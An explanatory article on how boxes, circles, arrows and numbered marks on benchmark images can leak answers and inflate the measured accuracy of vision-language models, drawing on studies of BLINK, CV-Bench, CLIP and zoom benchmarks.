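# Answer-leaking marks in visual question answering benchmarks: how boxes, circles and arrows drawn on images can inflate the accuracy of vision-language models

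## When does a mark on an image give the answer away?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "how many chairs are there?", it might reply "four". This task is called visual question answering (VQA), and researchers compare models on it using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images, questions and correct answers. Many benchmark images have marks, which are things someone added after the camera took the picture, such as a red box, a circle, an arrow or a letter next to an object. Most marks are there for a good reason, but some give away where to look or which answer to pick, which makes a correct answer weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

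Many VQA benchmarks use multiple choice because it is easy to score. The model picks one of several lettered options, and its accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from blind guessing. With K options that is 1/K, so 25% for four options and 50% for two. Benchmarks often mix the two, and then the chance level is an average. In BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception with 14 tasks, the chance levels of the tasks run from 25% to 50% and average 38.09%. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported in *BLINK* that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, had an accuracy of 51.26%, only 13.17 points above chance.

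Scoring also requires extracting the letter from the model. Fu and colleagues searched the reply for it by exact matching. Where this failed, a second language model matched the reply to an option or reported that none fitted. *The Cost of Language* (2026), a later study that also used BLINK, ignores the written reply and takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates as the most likely continuation. A letter that the question did not offer counts as wrong. Both procedures record only the letter, so a model that reached the right answer by following an arrow gets the same score as one that analyzed the picture.

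### Where the marks come from

Benchmark designers draw most of the marks that matter for BLINK-style tests in order to pose the question. "Which of these two points is closer to the camera?" is hard to ask without marking the points. Fu and colleagues say that classic vision tasks had dropped out of language-based testing partly because words are too imprecise to identify a single spot in an image. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, compare marking an image to pointing at a place on a map, which people find more natural than reading out its latitude and longitude.

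Other marks get into a test without anyone planning them. An annotator writing a question about a small detail may outline it while working, then save the outlined copy. The mark may also already be in the source figure, such as an arrow at the lesion in a radiology teaching case, labels on a textbook diagram, or a highlighted button in a software screenshot, and it stays there when someone collects the figure for a benchmark. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six medical question sets, found 4,970 manual markups or overlays across 13,940 images, so such marks are not rare, at least in medicine.

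A reader can't always tell from a paper's figures which images the models received. One figure in *Teach with Blinks* (2026) pairs a photograph of a tower with a question about the time on the clock face on its right side. A red box marks the relevant region, but according to the caption, the box appears only in the figure and all the models received the original image. Six of the seven models compared got the time wrong. Including the box in their input would presumably have made the same question easier.

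### One box, three questions

Suppose a photograph shows a busy shopping street with twenty signs, and someone has drawn a red box around one of them. The boxed sign belongs to the only pharmacy in the street and is the only sign with a phone number on it.

A *referring mark* is one that the question mentions and can't be answered without, such as the box in "What is in the red box?" This box is harmless because it shows the model which object to identify but gives no hint of what the object is.

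Suppose the question about the same image is instead "what is the phone number on the sign?" This question also makes sense on the clean image (the same image without the mark under study), since only one sign has a number. But without the box, the model would have to go through twenty signs to find the number, while with the box it only has to read the digits. The box is a *locating mark* because it shows where the evidence is, although the question does not mention the box.

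Suppose a model finds the right sign 60% of the time and, once it has found it, reads the number correctly 90% of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of such questions right on clean images. If it always follows the box, it gets 90% right on marked images, even though its ability to search hasn't changed.

The third question is "which of these four signs is a pharmacy's?", with four of the signs as options. The box is now around only the correct option. A model that cannot read and cannot tell a pharmacy from a bakery will still answer correctly if it picks the boxed option, whereas guessing would succeed one time in four. A mark that singles out one answer option, or the object that stands for it, is an *endorsing mark*. It is *helpful* when it falls on the correct option and *misleading* when it falls on a wrong one, such as the bakery's sign, where it would lead the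 same model to a wrong answer.

These working labels describe how a mark relates to a particular question, regardless of the mark's shape or colour. Much of the literature calls all such marks "visual prompts" without distinguishing between them. Some marks are hard to classify. For example, *zwz 37k*, a question set on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, contains the question "What color is the hull of the boat on the right?", followed by an instruction to consider only what is inside a red box. Because the text mentions the box, the wording makes it a referring mark. But "the boat on the right" may already be enough to identify the boat. If so, the question would still make sense without the box, which mainly saves the model from searching for the boat, and the box belongs with the locating marks when judging a score.

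### What counts as a leak

Whether the box in the street photograph makes the score misleading depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the phone-number question is in a benchmark of finding small details in large scenes, the box shows the model where to look, which is a good part of the task. The 36-point difference between 54% and 90% in the invented example is then inflation, because it comes from the mark and not from the ability under test. If the same question is in a benchmark of reading text in photographs, 90% is arguably the better measurement, because the clean-image score of 54% also depends on searching and so understates how well the model reads.

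A mark leaks if it supplies part of what the benchmark's score is said to measure. Whether it does depends on the question and the claim about the score, as well as the mark itself. Even the harmless first question, "what is in the red box?", can be a problem. If a benchmark presented it as a test of whether models notice objects in cluttered scenes, the box would already point out the object.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about medical images. They want to measure whether a model can choose the best answer by combining what the image shows with the relevant clinical text and the meaning of the options. They define a shortcut as a signal irrelevant to that ability that lets a model pick the right option more often than chance without using the image as intended. They insist on judging each item separately. A chest tube in an X-ray may be the very finding that the question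 is about, or it may reveal the diagnosis by showing how doctors treated the patient. An arrow, they write, "may define the task". If the question is "which structure does the arrow point to?", the arrow is a necessary part of it. If the question is "what abnormality does this image show?" and the arrow points to a hairline fracture, the model no longer has to find the fracture, which is the hardest part of reading the image. They also note that the same annotation can be useful when a model works as an assistant and invalid in a benchmark of unaided search.

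Read literally, Wang and colleagues' definition fits endorsing marks better than locating ones, because a box around a phone number does not by itself let a model choose the right digits. But they list an annotation that points to the target among their examples of shortcuts, so they evidently mean to include marks that take a model only part of the way to the answer. The phrase "supplies part of" makes that explicit.

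### Two benchmarks that depend on marks

It would be a mistake to conclude that benchmark designers should simply erase everything. Two widely used benchmarks would lose many of their questions.

BLINK turns 14 classic computer vision tasks into multiple-choice questions that people can mostly answer at a glance. Fu and colleagues count 3,807 questions in the appendix to their preprint, *Blink* (2024), and 1,946 of them (just over half) use drawn marks. In the relative depth task, two circles labelled A and B mark two points, and the model has to decide which is closer to the camera. In the correspondence tasks, a circle marks a reference point in one image, and the model has to find the matching point among four circled candidates in another. In the object localisation task, the model has to judge the marks themselves. The image shows two boxes, one the true outline of an object and the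 other a randomly distorted copy, and the model has to say which fits the object better.

In all these tasks the candidates get the same kind of mark, so the marks don't favour any option. The marks do mean that the model doesn't have to find the points itself, but BLINK doesn't claim to measure that skill. For the question of which of two surfaces is darker, BLINK uses white circles instead of the red ones used in other tasks, to avoid confusion about colour.

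A referring mark can even make a question harder, because the model has to find the mark first. Fu and colleagues examined 140 of GPT-4V's errors and found that in 20% of them the model had misjudged where the circle was. People averaged 95.70% on BLINK. The best model in the 2024 paper reached 59.03%, but that paper's model scores are now only of historical interest. In *CueClash* (2026), a different test about relations between objects in three-dimensional space, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86%, compared with 50% when it was given only the text.

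Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Cambrian-1*, built CV-Bench by converting existing image datasets, whose annotations already recorded what was where, into 2,638 questions that people then checked by hand. It has four tasks:

| Task | Questions | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Where is one object relative to another? | 650 | boxes, to avoid ambiguity when an object type appears more than once |
| How many objects of a kind are there? | 788 | none described |
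| Which of two objects is closer to the camera? | 600 | boxes in two colours |
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 600 | boxes in three colours |

The boxes show which objects a question refers to. A bedroom may contain three pillows, and "is the pillow closer than the desk?" then has no single answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) reproduces a typical question, which asks whether a pillow or a desk is closer to the camera and adds in brackets that the pillow has a red box around it and the desk a blue one. Both options have a box and the text mentions both, so these are referring marks. The model doesn't have to find the pillow, but the task is to judge depth.

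A small change to a box can make it hint at an answer as well as show what an option refers to. Balasubramanian and colleagues thickened one of two boxes, leaving the question's text unchanged, to see whether models would lean towards the option that box belonged to. They call such a feature a bias if it systematically sways a model's predictions in ways unrelated to the actual answer. Bias therefore depends on the model, whereas a leak depends on the question and what its creators claim it tests. If a model ignores box thickness, a thick box around the right answer is still a leak, but it doesn't inflate that model's score. Measuring the inflation requires comparing the model's scores on the same questions with and without the mark.

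Two other faults can raise scores on image benchmarks without any marks. First, a model can answer some questions without the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, with no image. A filter that removes such questions will not catch a leaking mark, because it tests the model without the image and therefore without the mark. Second, a model may have been trained on the test questions and have memorized the answers.

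## Why do vision-language models follow marks?

Vision-language models often follow marks without special training. The most likely reason is that people draw circles and arrows on some of the pictures they post online, usually to mark what the accompanying text is about, and models learn the connection in training. The evidence for this is fairly good for CLIP, an older model, and weaker for current ones.

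### Red circles and CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) scores how well an image matches a piece of text, but doesn't answer questions. It learned this scoring from 400 million captioned images. To classify a photograph, a researcher scores it against "an image of a cat", "an image of a dog" and so on, and picks the text with the highest score.

Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, kept the text fixed and varied the image. To find a dog's right ear, for example, they would make many copies of the photograph, each with a thin red circle in a different place, and use CLIP to score every copy against a text like "an image of the right ear of a dog". They took the circle's position in the best-scoring copy as CLIP's answer. If circles had no effect on CLIP, all the copies would score about the same and the answer would be little better than a guess.

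In one task, CLIP had to match the names of a bird's body parts to given points in a photograph. It got 58.2% right when the points were circled, against 8.2% for random matching. Cropping the image around each point, the usual way to direct such a model to a place, gave 25.5%. In a harder version, where CLIP had to pick the location from a grid laid over the bird, circles gave 45.2% and crops 21.3%. Shtedritski and colleagues suggest that crops do worse because they remove the surroundings. A tight crop of an ear, for instance, may not show which side of the head it is on.

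Results were more mixed when CLIP had to find the object that matched a phrase such as "fourth dog from the right". On one set of descriptions of people, the circle method got 63.9%, and ReCLIP, an earlier method based on crops, got 50.1%. On a set of descriptions of other objects, ReCLIP led 47.1% to 39.9%, with the help of hand-written rules for words like "left" and "bigger". The circle method's 63.9% also depended on extra copies of each image in which everything outside the circle was blurry or grey. Without those copies, it got 54.7%.

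The shape of the mark mattered too. When the researchers tried each shape in several colours and sizes on the bird task, circles averaged 33.5%, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Red circles did slightly better than circles of other colours. Visibility doesn't seem to explain this, because red is common in photographs and purple would stand out more. Shtedritski and colleagues think red circles work best because people tend to draw them, so CLIP's training images contained them.

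They could check this only in part, because they had no access to CLIP's full training data. They did have YFCC15M, a 15-million-image part of it. They trained a classifier to detect drawn annotations, ran it on 6 million of the images and looked through the 10,000 highest-scoring ones by hand. Only 70 had marks, or about one in 86,000 of the images scanned, though the classifier may have missed some. Of the marks, 73% were circles and the rest rectangles, and 65% were red. At the same rate, the full 400 million images would include about 4,700 marked ones, which is a small number to learn from.

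Comparing models supports the idea that learning to follow marks takes a lot of data and a large model. On the bird task, the smallest CLIP model got 19.1% and the best got 58.2%, with the same training images. A model with about 300 million parameters got 47.9% after training on the full 400 million images, but one of the same size got only 15.0% after training on YFCC15M alone. More data did not always help. A similar model trained on 2 billion images from another collection, LAION-2B, got 33.9%. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that LAION-2B's creators had filtered for attractive pictures and so lost many annotated ones. All this evidence is circumstantial, because the researchers did not test the idea directly by removing the marked images, training CLIP again and checking whether it still follows circles.

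Circles also brought in associations unrelated to location. Shtedritski and colleagues had CLIP label 1,000 computer-generated faces using positive labels such as "honest man", neutral ones such as "man" and criminal ones such as "thief". The best model from the bird task assigned a criminal label to 63.9% of the faces without a circle and 80.9% with one. On photographs of people, the share rose from 29.8% to 47.9%. Four of the five models tested showed an increase on both sets, while the fifth showed a small drop on the generated faces. The researchers suspect that the training data included missing-person notices and police footage with people circled.

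A circle's effect on a model therefore depends on what circles appeared with in its training data. If answer keys and worked solutions online tend to have the right option circled, a model could learn that association in the same way and would then favour circled options. The CLIP experiments did not test this.

### Numbers on regions

Unlike CLIP, a model that writes text can refer to a mark in its answer. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses this ability. A segmentation program divides the image into regions, such as objects and their parts, and the method prints a different number on each one. To stop numbers from landing on the wrong object, it handles the smallest regions first and puts each number as far as possible from the region's edges. The model can then reply that the laptop behind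 the beer bottle is number 6, instead of describing its location in words or coordinates.

GPT-4V's accuracy at finding objects from a description rose from 25.7% to 86.4% when numbered marks were added, on a sample of 177 objects in 100 photographs. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the marks, because without them GPT-4V had to write out the coordinates of a box, which it did badly. Once the marks were added, it only had to choose the number of a region that the segmentation program had already outlined. The gain therefore shows that GPT-4V could link numbers to regions, but it is weak evidence that the model recognized the objects any better.

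GPT-4V also used the numbers when the prompt didn't mention them, which is more relevant to leakage. When the researchers asked what was in a picture of food, it listed a loaf (1), a creamy fruit mixture (2) and sliced fruits (3). A mark can thus affect an answer even when the question doesn't refer to it, as a locating mark would have to.

Two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the numbers. Yang and colleagues guess that GPT-4V did better because of its scale, and perhaps because it was trained on charts and figures from the literature, which usually have labels. They admit that they have no facts about its training to support this.

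### Which marks can newer models perceive?

A mark can leak an answer only to a model that perceives it. *VP-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 28 models perceive marks. (Feng, Lian and colleagues have a different benchmark called VPBench.) Stage 1 of *VP-Bench* has more than 30,000 multiple-choice questions about marks that software drew on everyday photographs. The marks come in eight shapes and 355 combinations of shape, colour, line width and style. The questions ask whether a certain mark is in the image, how many marks there are, where a mark is, or which object it refers to. Some ask about a mark that is not there, to catch models that answer as if it were.

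| Shape | Models' average accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 87.49% | 97.29% |
| Tag (a small letter or number) | 85.26% | 89.00% |
| Oval | 85.02% | 94.87% |
| Contour (the object's outline) | 85.00% | 87.68% |
| Arrow | 79.66% | 92.62% |
| Mask (a filled area) | 69.88% | 85.28% |
| Scribble | 69.39% | 82.80% |
| Point | 67.22% | 90.68% |

Each question had at most four options, so guessing would get at least 25%, and even the 67.22% average for points is well above chance. Accuracy on points varied widely by model, from 40.75% for the weakest to 84.28% for the strongest, so the same dot in a benchmark image could help one model but not another.

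Models averaged 85.62% when asked whether a mark was present, but 70.21% when asked which object it referred to. The second figure matters more for leakage because a mark that shows where to look helps a model only if the model connects it with the right object.

As with CLIP, larger models tended to do better. In the InternVL3 family, accuracy rose from 71.46% for the smallest model to 87.97% for the largest, just short of the human average of 90.03%. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably perceive marks better.

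Training on marked images had less predictable effects. ViP-LLaVA is a version of LLaVA whose training also included such images. The smaller ViP-LLaVA scored 72.58%, compared with 63.95% for LLaVA-1.5 of the same size, but the larger one scored 68.12%, compared with 75.47% for its counterpart. Even if models follow marks because of their training data, adding more marked images evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement.

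Xu and colleagues also tested whether describing the mark in the prompt helps. The description is a general definition, for example that an arrow is a symbol that points to a target, and does not reveal where the mark is. It raised InternVL3-78B's average from 81.30% to 87.97% and that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, another large open model, from 76.89% to 82.77%. It made almost no difference for boxes. For masks, it added 29 percentage points for InternVL3-78B and 27 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. For point marks, InternVL3-78B gained 12 percentage points and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 3.

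The jump for masks may come more from language than from vision. The question "Where is the red mask?" is confusing if "mask" is read as something worn on the face. A model could detect the red area and still answer wrongly, so a low score in this test does not prove that a mark is safe to leave in an image. A high score also does not prove that a model would follow the same mark unprompted, because the Stage 1 questions mention the mark and questions with a locating mark do not.

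### What happens inside the model

A VLM divides an image into small patches and represents each patch as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which the model updates layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between patches and words. The activations for a patch of green pixels can therefore include information about things nearby, such as a label.

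Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, found that VLMs attach a shared internal tag to an object's image patches and to the words that refer to it. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, looked for similar tags that come from drawn marks. They made simple images with four rows, each containing a symbol (&, $, # or @) and one coloured shape, and asked questions such as "What is in row @?" Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered all of these correctly.

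They then transplanted activations from one image to another. Suppose the first image had a green square in row @. They copied the activations for the square's patches into the second image, replacing those for the shape in row &, and left the symbols' activations unchanged. When asked what was in row @ of the second image, the model answered that it was the green square, even though the square was now next to the &. Over many such swaps, the model named the shape that had been beside the symbol in the shape's original image 98% of the time, and the shape now beside the symbol 2% of the time.

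The shape's activations must therefore have included something that tied it to its old symbol. Hasani and colleagues call this a *grounding ID*. In a further test, the second image had entirely different symbols, and the question was about one that appeared only in the first. The model still named the transplanted shape in 86% of the cases where it had correctly answered "none" before the swap, so it wasn't just inventing an answer whenever it was asked about a missing symbol.

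Grounding IDs are a good explanation of how models use referring marks. When a BLINK question asks about point A, the model's representation of that spot probably includes the letter. It is less clear whether Grounding IDs explain how a red box influences a model when the question doesn't mention it, because the prompt in the swap experiments referred to the symbols.

In another experiment, closer to that case, Hasani and colleagues asked the same model to list everything in images of 20 coloured shapes. Its accuracy was 12% on unmarked images. It rose to 24% when they divided the image into rows with lines and symbols but left the prompt unchanged, and to 40% when the prompt also mentioned the symbols. So marks can help even when the prompt doesn't mention them, at least in crowded images. With only ten shapes, the unmentioned marks lowered accuracy slightly, from 42% to 38%. These marks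 also covered the whole image evenly, whereas a leaking mark singles something out.

Research on how models choose what to describe may eventually explain why they follow marks. *Gaze Heads* (2026) reports that fewer than 9% of a VLM's attention heads control which region of an image it describes, and that intervening on these heads changes the description without retraining. Models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters have similar sets of these heads. A red box might work by attracting them, but the study is about image regions in general, mainly comic panels, not drawn marks.

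Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on endorsing marks. In *Beyond What They Say*, they found that VLMs often choose a wrong option when a mark singles it out. To see what the mark changes inside the model, they used pictures of coloured polygons with five answer options. They took the model's activations just before it answered and inserted them into a separate prompt with no image or explanation. They then measured the probability the model gave to the wrong option that the mark had endorsed.

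That probability was higher with activations from marked images than with activations from clean versions of the same images. The average increase across 30 images was 38.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 48.5 for InternVL3.5-8B and 8.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. The Qwen3.5-9B result is shaky because its activations from marked images did not clearly raise the probability above that of the text-only prompt with nothing inserted. Of the three depths tested in each model, only the deepest gave a clear effect. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability rose both in the 13 cases where the model switched to the marked option without mentioning the mark and in the four where it mentioned it.

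This shows that the mark affects the activations from which the model produces its answer, which is not very surprising given that the answer changes. Reading the probabilities directly from the original run gave similar increases of 40.2, 59.3 and 8.9 points. Rahimiakbar and colleagues caution that the transplanted activations may carry only a preference for an answer, perhaps just for a letter such as C, and no information about the mark's presence. The test therefore does not establish that the model was in any sense aware of the mark, or that these activations caused its original wrong answer.

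## How much does it help a model to be shown where to look?

Showing a model where to look can raise its accuracy by anywhere from zero to nearly 50 percentage points. The biggest gains come from enlarged crops, which magnify the region as well as show its location. Boxes drawn on the full image have added much less in direct tests.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

To answer a question about a detail in a large image, a model has to find the region with the evidence and then read it. "Reading" here includes recognizing a colour or counting objects. Let L be the chance that the model finds the region, r its accuracy once it has found it, and g its accuracy when it hasn't and has to guess. Then:

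accuracy = L·r + (1 − L)·g

The shop sign example, with L = 0.6 and r = 0.9, ignored lucky guesses. If the question has four options, g = 0.25, and guessing adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 percentage points, which raises accuracy on clean images from 54% to 64%. Accuracy with a box is still 90%, because L is 1 and the model never has to guess.

The gain from a box is (1 − L)(r − g), in this case 26 points. It is largest for a model that often fails to find the sign but reads it well once found. If the model found the sign 95% of the time, the box would add only about 3 points. If it found the sign 60% of the time but then read it correctly only 40% of the time, the box would add 6 points.

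This formula assumes that the VLM always follows the box and that the box doesn't change r, but a thick line could cover part of the evidence and lower r. The formula also assumes that the regions a VLM misses are no harder to read than the ones it finds, which is doubtful because small things are hard both to find and to read.

Finally, it assumes that a VLM that misses the evidence guesses evenly among the options, which can also be wrong. *ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose wrong options include mistakes that other models had made on the same images. Qwen3-VL-8B got 15.89% of the English multiple-choice questions right, while random guessing would get about 21.5%. When the model couldn't make out a detail, it tended to pick whatever seemed plausible in the scene.

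### Giving models the true region

Most experiments that give a model the true region use a crop, an enlarged cut-out of the relevant part of the image. Like a locating mark, a crop shows the model where the evidence is, but it can also make the evidence clearer. Models often have to shrink very large images before processing them. Wei, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zooming without Zooming* that this can erase small details, which a crop then recovers. So a box should mainly raise L, while a crop can raise both L and r.

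Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, grouped questions from TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, by how much of the image the answer took up. They tested each model with the photograph alone and then with a crop of the answer added. The crop raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points when the answer took up less than 0.5% of the image, but by under 3 points when it took up 5% or more. For LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model, the gains were about 31 and 6 points.

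Two benchmarks from 2026, Wei and colleagues' ZoomBench (845 questions) and Shen and colleagues' ZoomGainBench (1,000 questions), contain only questions about small details and include a crop for each question. The ZoomBench test replaced the full image with the crop, while the other two tests kept the full image and added the crop.

| Benchmark | Model | Full image | With the true crop |
|---|---|---|---|
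| TextVQA, smallest answers | GPT-4o | 65.76% | 75.63% |
| TextVQA, largest answers | GPT-4o | 69.17% | 71.72% |
| ZoomBench | GPT-5.1 | 47.22% | 70.06% |
| ZoomBench | Gemini-3-Flash | 59.29% | 78.34% |
| ZoomGainBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 32.13% | 80.24% |
| ZoomGainBench | GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.54% | 89.86% |

Across the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested, average accuracy rose from 49.97% to 71.14% with the crop. Accuracy on counting was still only 55.88%.

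These gains could come from helping the model find the evidence or from helping it read the evidence. Wei and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that models overlook details they could recognize if they attended to them. But a crop makes the evidence easier both to find and to read, so it can't separate the two explanations.

A drawn box is a better test because it shows the location without enlarging anything. Shen and colleagues drew a red box around the true region on the full image and told the model to focus on what was inside. The box raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, from 32.13% to 40.54% on ZoomGainBench. On ZoomBench, its accuracy was 50.30% with or without the box. A box that the prompt didn't mention might help less.

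On ZoomGainBench, the box added about 8 points and the crop 48. If the box raised L to 1, the model's r on full images was only about 41%. The formula then gives an L of 72% to 79% on clean images, depending on the assumption about guessing. This rough estimate suggests that the model usually found the right place but couldn't make out what was there.

The way Shen and colleagues chose their questions exaggerates this contrast. They had a strong model describe each region twice, once from the full image with a red box around the region and once from a crop. They then wrote questions only about details that were clear in the crop's description but unclear or missing in the full image's. They dropped any question that two other models couldn't usually answer from the crop. The benchmark therefore consists largely of questions for which a crop was enough but a box was not.

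Shen and colleagues also wrote questions for 300 of the regions from the crops alone, without this selection. Qwen3.5-9B answered 78.67% of these correctly from the full image with a box, and 86.00% from the crop. For these more ordinary questions about details, enlarging the region evidently matters much less once a box marks it. The gain from the box itself is unknown, because they don't give scores for these questions without it.

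Zhang and colleagues' measurements of attention in older models also suggest that reading is the main problem. They compared how much attention a model gave the region with the answer and other regions of the same size. In most layers, the right region got clearly more than average, and about as much when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. These are averages, though, so they don't show that the model found the region every time.

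Testing systems that choose their own crops shows more directly how well they find the relevant part of an image. *InCue* (2026) compares several on V\*, another benchmark of small details. Even with a crop window of half the image, the methods captured the target for only 68.1% to 83.2% of the questions.

How much a box helps also depends on the model's training. Wei and colleagues train models on images with red boxes around the relevant region, hoping the models will search better on images without boxes. Shen and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.5-9B on 9,000 such examples. On ZoomGainBench, the copy scored 44.07% on clean images and 56.69% on images with boxes. It led the original model by about 12 points without boxes and 16 with them, so it gained more from the boxes. A benchmark with leftover boxes could therefore exaggerate the advantage of models that had seen many boxes in training.

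### Cropping exam papers

A small study from July 2026, *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (McGinness, 2026), measured how much showing models where to look helps them grade handwritten exams. It used 126 students' papers from the 2025 Australian Physics Olympiad. The models graded one short question, whose correct answer was "friction", by replying 1 for right or 0 for wrong. McGinness compared their grades with those of human markers.

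Software used bounding boxes around the question and the student's answer to crop the scans. Despite the title, the models saw no drawn boxes. They saw either this crop or the full double-page spread, which included other answers and a large diagram of a snail. The eight open models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL families and used between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters at a time.

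| Prompt | Accuracy, full spread | Accuracy, crop | Tokens, full spread | Tokens, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.728 | 0.840 | 1,463 | 679 |
| Reason step by step | 0.734 | 0.817 | 1,549 | 694 |

Models process text and images in small units called tokens, and more tokens require more computation. Cropping more than halved the number of tokens, mostly because smaller images need fewer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference on average.

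The improvement varied widely between models. With direct answers, Llama 4 Scout improved from 0.66 to 0.90. The largest Qwen model got 0.94 either way, presumably because it could already find the answer on the full spread. The smallest Gemma model rose from 0.47 to 0.56, still close to chance, so it probably couldn't read the handwriting well enough to benefit much. The Qwen and Gemma results fit the formula, in which a box adds little if L is already high or r is low.

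Cropping also erased a difference between models. On the full spread, the largest Qwen model led the 32-billion-parameter one by 0.94 to 0.83, but on the crop both scored 0.94. If a benchmark supplied only crops, its scores would not show that the largest model does better on full spreads.

The study covers only one very simple question, and even the full-spread prompt told the models that the answer was near the top of the page. Cropping also removed distractions and may have made the writing clearer, so the gain doesn't measure search alone.

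### Who finds the region?

The exam scores are not necessarily inflated, because the answer was in nearly the same place on every paper and a program can crop new papers without knowing what the students wrote. For a school that wants to use such a system, 0.840 is a reasonable estimate of how the average model would do on this question. It would be misleading only as a measure of how well the models grade full pages.

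In general, if a system uses the image and the question to find the region and draw its own box, its higher score is a fair measure of the whole system, including any helper programs. But a benchmark that supplies the true box has done the search for the model, so the gain is inflation if the score is supposed to include search.

*R-CoV* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the first kind, which checks whether objects that a VLM mentions are really in the image. The VLM gives coordinates for the object, and the system draws a red box there. The VLM then describes the boxed area several times, and a language model checks whether the descriptions mention the object. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a handbag and, when asked to locate it, gave the position of a hand. Its descriptions of the boxed area didn't mention a handbag, so the system corrected the answer.

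Xie and colleagues tested this on 900 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. With extra checking and a box drawn on the image, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 87.00% to 91.56%. Most of the gain came from the extra checking, since accuracy was already 89.67% when the system ran the same procedure with the coordinates only in the text. The drawn box added the other 1.89 points, or 17 questions.

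In a separate test on image captions, the researchers compared the system's own boxes with true ones from the dataset's annotations. Without the system, 52% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned at least one object that wasn't there. The figure fell to 30% with the system's own boxes, and to 24% when the researchers replaced its boxes for real objects with the true ones. The further 6-point drop depended on annotations, which the system wouldn't have for a new photograph. The true boxes also slightly lowered F1, a combined measure of how accurate and complete the captions were, from 77.5 to 76.7.

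In *Fast or Slow?*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a system that marks an image only when the question seems hard. The system first queries the VLM three times about whether it can answer the question. If any response is no, a language model picks out the key objects in the question, and a segmentation program finds and highlights them in the image. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B on three benchmarks, which cover science questions, text in photographs, and pictures taken by blind people.

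| What the system marks | ScienceQA | TextVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| Key objects, for hard questions only | 74.4% | 63.6% | 58.5% |
| Key objects, for every question | 72.2% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| All objects, for every question | 71.3% | 61.5% | 54.0% |

Marking everything, as in Yang and colleagues' method of numbered regions, had almost no effect. Jiang and colleagues think that unnecessary marks distract the model. Selective marking also helped GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, but they answered only 8 and 6 more questions correctly, respectively, out of a sample of 250. All these gains are small compared with those from true crops, probably in part because a system can put its own marks in the wrong place.

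In some tasks, such as counting, nearly all the work is finding the objects. In *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing*, Chua, Zolotas and Arana-Catania (2025) asked VLMs to count aircraft in satellite images, with and without boxes from a separate detection program. They prompted the models to use the boxes. ChatGPT-4o's average error barely changed on clear images, from 8.45 to 8.27 aircraft, but it halved on images with added noise, from 17.27 to 8.54. Gemini 1.5 Flash's error on clear images fell from 35 to 16.27.

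With a box around every aircraft, a model can answer by counting boxes. Chua and colleagues do not report how well the detector counts by itself, so it isn't clear what the VLM contributed. Still, the combined system had to find the aircraft itself. A benchmark that supplied true boxes around all the aircraft would almost give away the answer, even though the boxes wouldn't single out an option the way an endorsing mark does.

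### When showing the region does not help

Cropping an image can remove context that a model needs. When Xie and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 only the crop instead of the full image with a box, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell to 83.89%, below the 87.00% it got with no checking. They attribute the drop to the loss of context. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) gives examples from documents and charts, where a number makes little sense without its unit, or a mark on a chart without its axis.

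The effect also depends on the question. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) reports that cropping helped with reading text and recognizing attributes but made questions about counting and location harder. On ZoomBench, crops improved counting, probably because its creators wrote the questions from the crops, so each crop contained everything to be counted. An automatically chosen crop may leave some of it out. In *CropVLM* (2025), crops chosen by a helper model corrected some of GPT-4.1 nano's answers but led it away from the right answer in other cases.

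A box drawn on the full image keeps the context, but it can cover details. In Xie and colleagues' test, accuracy was 91.56% with a line one pixel thick and 89.34% with a line four pixels thick, a difference of only 20 questions.

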